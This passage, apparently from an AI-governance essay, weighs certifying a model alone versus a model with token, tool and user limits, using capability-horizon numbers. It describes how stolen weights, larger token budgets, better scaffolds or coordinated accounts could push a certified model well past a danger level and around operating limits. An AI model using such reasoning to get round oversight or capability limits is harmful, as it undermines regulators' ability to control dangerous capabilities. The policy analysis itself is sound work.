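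Theft gives the same freedom to fewer people. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a small group has them, but not after thousands of downloads. But a theft may go unnoticed, and a thief has good reason to keep quiet about improvements. Even if authorities recovered the stolen copy, they couldn't establish that it was the only one, because nobody has a way to verify that every copy of a model is gone. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines.

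A developer's own use of its model is also a problem, because the company would be enforcing limits on itself. Few of the mechanisms in *Beyond Training* address a dishonest developer. Hardware could help by proving to an outsider which model a machine is running. Cloud companies already sell some of the technology this requires, but Ansari found that none of the four providers studied offered it through the interface customers use to reach a model.

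### Certifying the model or the system

A regulator could certify the model by itself, assuming that people will use it with any enhancement they can find. Or it could certify a system, meaning the model plus limits on tokens, tools and users, and treat any use outside those limits as uncertified.

What the cap limits greatly affects which models pass. In the previous section's example, with a danger level of 40 hours, a certificate for the model alone had to allow for both larger token budgets and better scaffolds, so the measured horizon had to stay below 2.9 hours. If a host reliably holds every task to the small budget of 2.5 million tokens, the certificate only has to allow for the twofold gain from scaffolds, and the limit rises to 20 hours.

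The regulator could then admit a model about seven times as capable on this measure. But if someone stole a model certified at just under 20 hours, ran it with 50 million tokens and found the better scaffold, its horizon could reach almost 280 hours, seven times the danger level. Users coordinating several accounts might achieve part of that gain without stealing the model. A certificate for the system therefore depends on the host's security and honesty in a way that a certificate for the model doesn't.

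Certifying the model is also simpler to enforce. An inspector with access to the weights can compare them with the file the assessor tested, and nobody has to watch what customers do. But the assessor must predict every important enhancement, and any that it misses reduce the margin. Certifying a system lets the assessor test something closer to what people use, but thousands of businesses build their own scaffolds around the same hosted model, and no regulator could test them all. The certificate would have to define a permitted range of combinations, and the assessor would test the most capable one.

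Either choice restricts harmless users. A strict certificate for the model denies everyone a more capable model, including people who would only have used it for short tasks. Operating limits affect people with long tasks, such as Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took about six billion tokens, or 2,400 times the 2.5 million in the example. Exceptions for vetted users would help, but someone would have to do the vetting, and small organisations would probably find it harder to pass than large ones.

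When a model's weights are open, nobody can enforce operating limits, so only a certificate for the model itself has any meaning. For a hosted model, certifying the system seems reasonable as long as the assessor also reports what the model could do without the limits. The regulator would then know what capabilities a thief would gain by stealing the weights, and could require security to match.
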